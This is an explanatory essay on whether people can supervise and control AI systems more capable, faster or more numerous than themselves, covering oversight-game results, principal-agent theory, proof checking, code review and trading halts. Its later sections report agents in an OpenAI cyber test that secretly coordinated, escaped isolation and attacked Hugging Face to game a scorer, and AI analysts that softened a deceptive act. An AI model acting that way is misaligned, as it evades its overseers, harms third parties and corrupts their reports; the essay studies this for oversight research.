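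A large enough advantage in skill can make up for a missing knight, which normally decides a game between equally strong grandmasters. Players report that a version of the program Leela, starting without one of its knights, won 19 games against the grandmaster Alex Lenderman, drew 3 and lost 2. That is 20.5 points out of 24, or 85%, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 rating points. With all its pieces, a program at Stockfish's level leads a player rated 2600 by about 950 points. If Lenderman is near that level, the missing knight reduced Leela's lead by roughly 650 points.

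*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* covers larger handicaps, from two knights to a queen and both rooks, in games on the website Lichess. It groups the results by the human player's rating to show how much material players at each level need. The figures are rough because some groups contain too few games for a confident conclusion, one user played more than a thousand of the games, and, according to the post, the results may be biased in Leela's favour.

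Leela's success at odds also depended on training. An ordinary chess program calculates its moves against perfect replies, so when it starts without a piece, it may evaluate the game as lost and choose moves that make it easier for the opponent to win. Leela's developers trained a version on positions with pieces missing, which made it much better at setting problems for a fallible opponent. Overcoming a lack of resources is therefore partly a separate skill, and a chess program can practise it in millions of games. An AI system could not rehearse a struggle with human institutions nearly as often or as realistically.

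The kind of material matters as well as the amount. One amateur found that he could win when Leela started without its bishops and knights. After a few exchanges, Leela had so few possible moves that he could check each one for danger. Players usually value a queen and a rook slightly more than those four pieces, but he expected to lose if Leela started without them instead, because it would have more pieces left to trick him with. Limiting what an opponent can do may therefore protect a weaker player better than a larger advantage in material.

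The real world differs from chess in some ways that favour a clever opponent with few resources. A chess player cannot earn new pieces, whereas someone with a good business can turn a little money into a lot. The player with more pieces also sees the whole board, while people might not know they were in a contest. An AI system might also find a move that nobody had thought possible, such as exploiting an unknown flaw in widely used software.

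Other differences favour people. They can act without waiting for a turn, change the rules, cut off the power, call on allies and use AI systems of their own. Long calculation is worthwhile in chess because the rules fix what can happen next, whereas a plan for the real world has to survive events that nobody can foresee. The difficulty of prediction is one of the points that the computer scientists Barak and Edelman make in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. No one has a rating for the world as a whole, so the figure of 650 points for a knight can't be converted into money or computing power.

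### What an estimate of power would need

Capability tests measure a system's skill, but estimating its power also requires measuring its resources. For most of these resources, a misleading figure is easier to find than an accurate one.

| Resource | What to measure | Misleading substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Money | What the system can spend or transfer without a person's signature | What it earns for its owner |
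| Access | The networks, records and machines that its accounts can reach | How many people use it |
| Permissions | The largest action it can take without approval, and how often reviewers refuse a request | Whether a person formally approves its actions |
| Physical means | The vehicles, robots and laboratories that obey its commands, and how long they work without human upkeep | How many robots exist |
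| Allies | The people and organisations that would go on helping it after the authorities told them to stop | How many people like it |

An estimate of an AI system's power should cover all its copies together. If a company lets each of 1,000 copies spend $1,000 without approval, together they can spend $1 million, even though no single payment looks important. The estimate should also include how quickly people could take each resource away. A system with $10 million in an account that its bank can freeze within a minute may have less power than one with $1 million in accounts that nobody knows about.

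The rows cannot simply be added up, because a system can use one resource to get another. Money can buy access, and an ally can sign a lease or carry a parcel. The importance of each resource therefore depends mainly on what else the system could obtain with it before anyone intervened.

An organisation could find much of this in its own records of payment limits, account permissions and refused requests. Allies are the hardest to count, because many people may be willing to help a system while it is useful and legal, but few will know in advance what they would do if helping it became a crime.

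## Supervising systems more skilled than their supervisors

People can keep control of work they lack the skill to do. Patients decide whether to have operations that hardly any of them could perform, and a company's board approves or cancels projects whose engineering most of its members don't understand. So a gap in skill is not enough to establish step 6 of the argument, that people cannot supervise the work of AI systems.

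People who depend on experts more skilled than themselves rely on more than their own skill. A patient having knee surgery can ask a second surgeon beforehand, check afterwards whether her knee bends, and sue if it doesn't. A licensing body can stop a bad surgeon from practising, and most surgeons want their patients to recover anyway. These safeguards work less well when it is hard to judge the work from its result. A patient who never needed the operation will usually recover too, so she may never learn that it was unnecessary.

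### Principals and agents

Economists study such arrangements as principal-agent problems. The principal delegates a task to an agent whose interests differ from hers, and she cannot see everything the agent knows and does. The agent may then earn an "agency rent", a benefit beyond the minimum needed to get him to do the work, such as a higher fee or an easier day. The principal may also get less of what she wanted. If she could see every idle hour, she could write a contract that deducted pay for it.

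The economist Robin Hanson applies this research to AI in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or a low number of complaints, until people have no real influence over where society is going. Hanson takes this to mean that more capable agents would leave their principals worse off than before, and says he knows of nothing in the economic literature to support it. In that literature, models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the principals' losses are still modest. Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom, and suspects the child would do better with more capable agents.

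Edward V of England was also twelve when he became king in April 1483, with his uncle Richard as Lord Protector. By the end of June Richard had taken the throne. He could do this without being unusually clever because he had custody of the boy and armed supporters, and no court could stop him. Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too* argues more generally that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions or rivals that can restrain the agent.

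*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) concludes that existing research gives little support to either side. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and consulted specialists but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also asked Christiano, who does not expect unusually high rents. In his scenario, AI systems collect ordinary rents for years and later use their wealth and influence against people's interests. Principal-agent models don't predict this later behavior, because they estimate only how much rent an agent can collect.

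Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which this assumption fails. People ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it develops a catalyst that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. Hanson replies in a comment on their post that ordinary principals overlook possibilities all the time. He argues that critics must either claim that AI is very different in this respect or accept that modelling such oversights would add to the existing research, in which case they should build the model. Carlier and Davidson doubt that such a model would help, because its result would follow directly from what the modeller assumed the principal had overlooked.

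A board that might overlook a dangerous design can usually find an outside engineer who would spot it. Supervisors of an AI system can likewise seek outside help when the system is more skilled than they are, but not when it is more skilled than every specialist in the field. The best human performance is therefore a more important benchmark for supervision than the average. Once a system passes it, supervisors can no longer get a second opinion from an equally skilled person, though they still have other means of control.

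Hanson lists several conditions that make agents harder to supervise. AI systems are easier to supervise than human agents in some of these respects and harder in others.

| Condition that makes supervision harder | How far it applies to AI systems |
|---|---|
| Others cannot see what the agent knows and does | An operator can record every action and repeat a task with a fresh copy, but cannot reliably read a system's aims from its weights |
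| Results are a poor guide to the agent's effort | Tests quickly show whether some kinds of code work, but not whether a business strategy is sound |
| The agent is hard to replace | Copies are interchangeable, but only a few companies have leading models |
| Agents can easily coordinate | Copies of one model may act alike without exchanging a message |

Principal-agent models usually assume that courts enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson find this assumption plausible while AI systems are about as clever as people, or if other powerful AI systems do the enforcing, but not if human institutions have become too weak to punish the agent. An AI system may also have no career to protect, unlike a surgeon, who fears losing her licence. Its developer can retrain it in a way no hospital can retrain a surgeon, but only if somebody notices what went wrong.

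Instructions also leave gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares them to contracts that don't cover every event, such as a contract for a crop of peas that omits what the buyer owes if the peas are rotten. Courts and trade customs fill the gaps in people's contracts, and developers have to train an AI system to fill the gaps in its instructions sensibly. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the economic analysis to AI agents that delegate to other AI agents. Each delegation adds a place where one party can hide information from the next.

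### When checking is easier than doing

Most people need several minutes to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but only a few seconds to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. They can check the answer without knowing how anyone found it. A supervisor of this kind of work needs only enough skill to check it, which may be far less than the skill needed to do it.

Other work can be harder to check than to do. Proving that a program has no flaws means ruling out every possible failure, while a single input that makes it fail proves that it has one. Someone looking for a malicious function hidden in a large program may therefore need more skill than the person who hid it. Nobody can quickly check pension advice either, because the result takes decades to appear.

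A mathematical proof can be on either side of this divide, depending on how its author writes it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, claiming progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and that most of the published results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro-scale computing on average. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

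Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs in full detail. A small program at its core checks each step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. People can rely on a proof that passes this check, however much cleverer than them its author was, even if they could not have found the proof themselves and perhaps cannot follow it.

Supervisors who use Lean to check a proof still have to read the theorem. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such numbers and so no exceptions. A model could similarly prove a statement that resembles a famous problem but contains a condition that makes it trivial. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* points out that independent mathematicians still need to assess a result's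 assumptions and significance. This takes expertise, but usually much less than finding the proof, since a theorem a few lines long may have a proof of hundreds of pages.

OpenAI warned that some of the manuscripts without a Lean proof could contain errors, and within a day it withdrew three. One had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on that manuscript. Mint reports that the company revised another 14 because of problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. These 17 are about 2% of the manuscripts, counting only the mistakes found so far. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that a mathematician's colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of their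 favourite problems.

OpenAI itself has had trouble judging proofs of this kind. In February 2026 it published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of these attempts is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts thought at least five were probably right, but found an error in one that the company had been confident about. In August OpenAI released ten other results, each with a proof that a machine could check, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). The company this time took responsibility for their correctness, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

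Few other fields have anything like Lean. A computer cannot check a diagnosis, a legal strategy or a plan for a new factory step by step against fixed rules. People who cannot judge such work themselves may have to ask another AI system to evaluate it.

### Weaker checkers against stronger systems

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains. In one such method, debate, two strong systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope that each debater will expose the other's false claims, so the judge only has to follow the argument, not produce it.

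Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful supervision depends on the gap in skill. They had language models play games in which one side tries to evade supervision and the other tries to stop it. They used the results to give each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. As in chess, the lower-rated side's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)), where the gap is the difference in ratings. This is 50% with no gap, 36% with a gap of 100 points and 9% with a gap of 400.

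The curve does not drop suddenly at human level or anywhere else. Even a supervisor exactly as good at the game as a determined opponent would lose half the time.

These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues compared them with a rating of general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model understands the game, then rise with general ability, and level off once the model plays perfectly. They found this pattern in a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts by saying 1, and then brings the total to 6, 11 and 16, will beat any opponent, however intelligent.

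The four supervision games were much less simple. The table gives the estimated success rates when the supervised system is 400 points ahead of its supervisor in general ability.

| Game | What the supervising side has to do | Which side gains more from general ability | Supervision succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a sixth player who is secretly eliminating them | Villagers | 13.5% |
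| Debate | A judge must pick the right answer after three rounds of argument | Judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A checker must notice a harmful change hidden in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company | Monitor | 9.4% |

A judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, so debate's 51.7% success rate, though by far the highest of the four games, is barely better than guessing. Random play almost never wins the other three games, so even a 10% success rate in them reflects some skill.

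The estimates assume that people use the best number of stages. In "nested" oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises an even stronger one. Adding stages makes the gap at each stage smaller, but every stage has to succeed. The next table shows this trade-off in two invented games with a total gap of 400 points, where skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. In the second game, the rules favour the supervisor by 400 points when both sides are equally able.

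| Number of stages | Balanced game | Game that favours the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Splitting the gap across a chain of AI supervisors makes oversight worse in the balanced game and slightly better in the other. Developers who hope to use such a chain therefore first need a task that gives the checker an advantage. A Lean proof gives about as large an advantage as possible, while a search for hidden flaws may give none.

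The rates at 400 points are also less certain than their decimal places suggest. When models played Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers did not clearly win more than half the time against the weakest checkers, so the 10.0% figure must come from extending the fitted lines beyond the games played. More capable attackers were better at writing harmful changes that worked, but no better at hiding them. Their advantage might therefore level off once nearly all their changes worked, and the supervisor would then do better than estimated.

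None of the games closely resembles real work. The researchers told the models to deceive, whereas a real system might rarely or never deceive, or might do so more skilfully after training. Many of the hidden changes in Backdoor Code would have been obvious to a person, and real attacks can span several files. In Wargames, another language model determined the outcome after each side had listed its actions, so success depended on whether that model accepted that an escape had worked. Debate assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, but copies of one model might cooperate to mislead the judge. Only language models played the games, so the results don't show how well people would have done.

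Even a good success rate can be too low if people need it many times. Engels and colleagues define a "control half-life", the time after which the chance of still being in control has fallen to one half. If every attempt at supervision fails with probability *p*, any failure is permanent, and attempts are a time τ apart, the half-life is:

τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − *p*)

With one attempt a month, a 10% risk of failure per attempt gives a half-life of under seven months, and a 1% risk gives just under six years. These figures treat every failure as permanent, which is a severe assumption because people recover from most mistakes. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an American limit of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of nuclear reactor operation.

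### Learning from a weaker teacher

Supervisors also influence a system during training, when they mark its answers. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied supervision by a weaker model by training a large model on labels from a small one, mistakes included. The large model generally did better than the small one, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalization. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to the performance of GPT-3.5 after training on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. To achieve this, the researchers had to encourage GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers when they differed from the labels.

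The usual measure is the share of the gap between the teacher's score and the score the pupil would get if trained on correct labels that the pupil recovers when trained by the teacher. For example, if the teacher scores 60% and the pupil would score 90% with correct labels, the gap is 30 points. A pupil that scores 80% after being trained by the teacher has recovered 20 of those points, or two-thirds of the gap.

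A strong model can outdo its teacher because it learned a great deal in earlier training. The teacher's labels mainly show it which of its abilities to use, and scattered mistakes in them form no pattern for it to copy. But the model may copy consistent mistakes. If human raters always prefer a confident answer to a correct one, for example, it may learn to sound confident. The experiments also used questions with known answers, so the researchers could measure how well the model had done. People supervising a system on work beyond their own ability would not have known answers to check against.

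Guo and colleagues (2024), whom Engels and colleagues cite, have since applied the idea to models that process images, and Lang and colleagues (2024) have analysed it mathematically. According to *Confirmation bias*, many others have shown that small, specialised checkers can improve a strong model in a particular respect. This is closer to how a board uses an outside auditor, who knows less about the business than its managers do but more about accounts.

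### The argument from the halting problem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues, more radically, that perfect supervision is impossible in principle. The paper derives this from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever.

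If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the checker to its own code, then runs for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops otherwise. The checker would be wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result from stopping to doing harm:

1. Assume that a perfect harm checker exists, which can tell for any program whether running it would harm people.
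2. Choose any program that is cut off from the world, so that it cannot harm anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program that first runs the chosen one and, if that ever stops, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people only if the chosen program stops.
5. The harm checker could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no perfect harm checker.

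None of these steps involves intelligence. The chosen program could be a few lines long, and the new one adds only a harmful instruction. Alfonseca and colleagues connect the proof to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program that a general-purpose computer can run. A laptop with enough memory can do this too, and so, as LeCun granted in his dispute with Hassabis, can a trained person with enough paper. If the proof showed that nobody can contain a superintelligence, it would also show that nobody can contain that laptop or that person.

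Alfonseca and colleagues accept that the result covers everyday software. They write that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't eventually lead to nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day without disaster. They doubt that we could be equally confident about a superintelligence, because programs that learn are harder to predict. That claim about learning programs may be true, but the proof does not support it.

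The proof also rules out less than the paper's title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a program whenever it would do harm and allowing it otherwise. A supervisor who blocks everything she cannot show to be safe can keep control without a perfect checker, though she will sometimes stop harmless work, which may be expensive.

People can get the right answer about some programs even without a method that works for all of them, as *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes about the halting problem. The "busy beaver", an example used by Alfonseca and colleagues, has since illustrated this. It is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can identify it. In 2016 nobody knew whether the best candidate with five internal states, which runs for 47,176,870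 steps, was the busy beaver. In 2024 an online collaboration showed that it was, with a computer-checked proof.

Engineers similarly prove that certain safety-critical programs, such as those for scheduling trains, behave as intended. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these methods work only for narrow kinds of program, whereas a superintelligence would take the state of the whole world as input. This is a serious practical difficulty that also applies to today's AI agents on the open internet. It arises from the number of situations a system can encounter, which can be very large even for a system of modest intelligence.

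### Control without judging the work

Supervisors have less to predict if they limit what a system can do. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that control takes many forms besides training a system to share human goals or having a person approve its actions. They list audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers, least privilege and formal verification. They also expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's work.

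Several of these are familiar from other machines. A fail-safe puts a machine into a harmless state when something breaks, the way a train's air brakes stop it when they lose pressure. A circuit breaker automatically stops activity when a measurement crosses a limit, and stock exchanges use one to halt trading after a steep fall in prices. Least privilege means giving each system only the access its task requires. Formal verification means proving that a program has a stated property, much like proving a theorem in Lean.

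Most of these controls don't require anyone to follow the system's reasoning. A bank's software can refuse every payment above $1,000, however intelligent the requester is. Trading can stop before the exchange's officials know why prices are falling. This is the best answer to the idea that control ends when a system becomes more skilled than its supervisors, because the supervisors no longer have to win an argument or detect a lie.

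*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. The familiar controls have a weakness that supports this criticism, because they rely on somebody to set the limits, update them when the work changes and notice when they no longer fit. That person needs to understand what the model can reach, though not everything about the model. Permission to edit a file and permission to run programs on a server may each look harmless, but together they could let a system run any program. A system that knows a network better than the network's administrators do may find such a combination before they do.

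Managing permissions is tedious, so organisations may save money by handing it to an AI system that does it well. After a few years, the remaining staff may not know which limits still apply or how to restore them after a fault. A company can check whether this has happened by asking its staff to withdraw all of a system's permissions, without the system's help, while keeping the business running.

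## Supervising work that is too fast and too plentiful to read

People can lose track of AI systems that are no more intelligent than they are, because the systems work quickly and many copies can run at once. A manager who would find any mistake in a report by reading it will still miss most of the mistakes if ten thousand reports arrive each morning.

### How much people can read

The share of a system's output that its supervisors can read is:

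share read = (*m* × *r*) / (*N* × *w*)

Here *m* readers each read *r* tokens a day, and *N* copies each write *w* tokens a day. A thousand copies writing 50 tokens a second produce about 4.3 billion tokens a day. If a reader gets through 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, the pace that Epoch AI assumes for human thought, reading all of it would take 18,000 people. A hundred readers would read about 0.6% of it.

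Even one copy would keep 18 readers busy, and that assumes they read for eight hours without a break, which nobody does. Checking a program or a contract also takes longer than reading it.

Supervisors can read less by skipping the copies' reasoning and reading only their actions. If actions make up a fiftieth of the text, 360 people could follow all thousand copies. But they would find it harder to tell why a copy did something. Doubling the number of copies would also require another 360 people.

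### Samples, summaries and AI reviewers

Reading a random sample can show that a system often writes careless code, but it will probably miss a single theft. Supervisors who read 0.6% of a day's output have a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one instance of a fault that occurs a thousand times that day, but only a 0.6% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once. They also have to recognise the fault from the excerpt alone, which is difficult if the harm comes from several steps that each look innocent.

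An automatic filter can select what people read. Suppose that the thousand copies take a million actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and that a filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones but also flags 1% of the others. It would raise about 10,100 alerts a day, and 100 readers would have just under five minutes for each. That workload is manageable, but 99 in every 100 alerts would be false, and people who see mostly false alarms tend to stop looking carefully.

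Summaries a hundredth as long as the original would cut the number of readers needed from 18,000 to 180. At this volume, another AI system would have to write the summaries, and the readers would depend on it to include what matters.

AI reviewers can read as fast as the copies write, so only they can review everything. But they may share the weaknesses of the copies they review. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are unrelated, both would miss only 1%. With a correlation of 0.39, which Kohli measured between the errors of different companies' models on a language test, both would miss about 4.5%. A copy checking another copy of the same model may do even worse.

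### A company that doubled its output

Some software companies already produce more code than their staff can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one such company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the shared version.

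| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

AI accounts for only part of the doubling. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and estimated the effect of AI tools at a factor of about 1.5. They cannot determine its exact size because developers chose when to start using the tools.

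The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, as before, and approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewing did not keep up with the total, so the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it has several possible explanations. The AI reviewers may have been good replacements for the human ones, much of the human review may have caught little, or faults may take longer than a few months to surface.

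Neither rate measures quality directly. The merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, and that is what changed. The second rate leaves out faults that nobody has found, because developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem with it. Both rates also miss outages and code that is becoming harder to maintain, as He and colleagues note. The company was an unusually favourable case, with many new projects and no limits on spending for AI tools. Most importantly, the study concerns ordinary mistakes, so it provides no evidence on whether the same thin review would catch a change that its author wanted to hide.

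Evidence from other organisations is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with signs of AI use than of others, typically by eight percentage points, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. The review rate was lowest for the most heavily automated contributors, falling below 30%. The same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so the low rate partly reflects these contributors' habits.

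*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests to open-source projects by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments than those from people. Both findings could be true if reviewers discuss some changes at length and accept many others without an explicit review.

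### Automated trading

Long before language models existed, stock markets had machines that acted too fast for their supervisors to keep up. On 6 May 2010, a US fund manager used a program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of futures contracts (agreements to buy or sell later at a set price). The program matched its pace to trading volume and ignored the price. Fast automated traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

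The two US market regulators later reported that these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds and held only about 200 more at the end. The Dow Jones share index fell about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of that in the next twenty.

An automatic mechanism at the Chicago futures exchange helped end the fall by pausing trading in the contract for five seconds. No person could have worked out what was happening in that time. The pause allowed time for selling to ease and buyers to return, and prices steadied when trading resumed.

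Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, had no such protection on 1 August 2012. Its staff installed new software on seven of eight servers, and old, unused code on the eighth began sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost over $460 million. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, which spread the fault to them.

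The trading program that nearly ruined Knight Capital had no intelligence, and the experts supervising it could have recognised any of its trades as a mistake.

After the 2010 crash, US regulators required automatic trading halts in individual shares, and in 2013 they replaced these with price bands. For large companies, the band usually extends 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A separate rule stops all share trading for 15 minutes after a market-wide fall of 7%, which happened on four days in March 2020.

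These halts restore some control without requiring anyone to match the machines' speed, but they have to be triggered by the right measure. The halts in force in 2012 did little to stop Knight, because the prices of most of the shares it traded moved too little to trigger them. A limit on the firm's own total orders would have worked much better. Halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015 there were almost 1,300, and traders struggled to price funds that held the halted shares.

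Markets are an easy case in some respects. A price is a single number that everyone can watch, a five-minute pause does little harm, and exchanges can cancel some mistaken trades afterwards. The work of a thousand AI agents has no comparable number that jumps when something goes wrong, and nobody can undo the release of stolen data. Designers of a halt for AI agents therefore have to choose other triggers, such as attempts to reach a forbidden network or an unusual volume of requests.

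### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of them found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. An internal research model powered about 95% of the attacking agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

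The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, and no person had told them to attack.

OpenAI's own technical report gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
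| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI shuts down a shared internal service that agents have taken over |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, until Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
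| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about separate activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

OpenAI therefore discovered its part in the attack a week after it had ended, and four days after the victim had announced it.

Wijk and colleagues also had too much to read in their investigation. OpenAI gave them the records of about 1,300 agents, many of them several million tokens long. Even if the records had averaged only a million tokens, three people reading for six days could have covered about 1/300 of the material. The team therefore used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol as analysts, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits, and the copies wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

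The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had given it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the write-up and suggested that it might sound too worrying, partly because the other agents had approved the change.

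The analysts may have been lenient because they shared the attackers' faults, since some of the attackers ran on the same model. But the leniency may have another cause, because the study did not compare these analysts with a different model. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of an analyst lying, but they could not rule it out. In their judgement, a person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but people could not have done the work in the time available.

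According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face also used AI in its own investigation, running an openly published Chinese model on its own machines to build a timeline from about 17,600 logged events. Commercial AI services had been unable to distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker.

However, volume does not explain why OpenAI missed the message board. The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files. If they averaged 100 tokens, one person could have read them all in 26 working days, so a team of five or six could have kept up as the agents wrote them. The messages were full of abbreviations and hard to follow, but even a few would have shown that supposedly isolated agents were talking to one another. OpenAI had seen such a board in May. Its report says that incident responders did not grasp the significance of the messages in early July.

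### Skill, speed, number or access

In the attack, the agents found flaws that the software's makers did not know about, which takes the skill of a good security researcher. But companies have faced skilled human attackers for decades, and OpenAI compares the agents' behaviour with that of coordinated human groups.

The agents' speed mattered more to Hugging Face than to OpenAI. On 11 July the agents went from a first data leak to running their own programs on Hugging Face's servers within a day. Slower agents might have done less damage before Hugging Face cut them off two days later. OpenAI had its first warning more than six weeks before the attack, so it could well have missed even agents working at a tenth of the speed.

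Having many agents brought advantages beyond extra working time. An agent that found something useful could post it for hundreds of others. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the rest. A lone agent would have been risking its only task. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. They also describe duplicated work and conflicts, and in the period they studied, the group never found the general method of cheating it was looking for.

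All of this was possible because the agents could reach a shared service, which they used to exchange messages and get to the internet. Without that access, they would have had much more trouble doing either. Access was probably the decisive factor in the sense that OpenAI could have changed it most easily, but it depended partly on the other factors. OpenAI had not granted the agents internet access. They obtained it through skill, and their number made success more likely. If each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, 1,200 agents making ten attempts each have about a 70% chance that at least one gets through.

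These four factors don't explain why the agents tried to cheat. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. OpenAI reports that they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which retells an article in *Fortune*, cites an analysis of the scoring by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. An agent that could not solve its task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so trying to cheat could not lower its mark.

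OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. These results are preliminary and come from a company testing its own safeguards. If they hold up, changing the instructions and software around models can make them far less dangerous without changing their skill, speed or number.

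### The case for ordinary security

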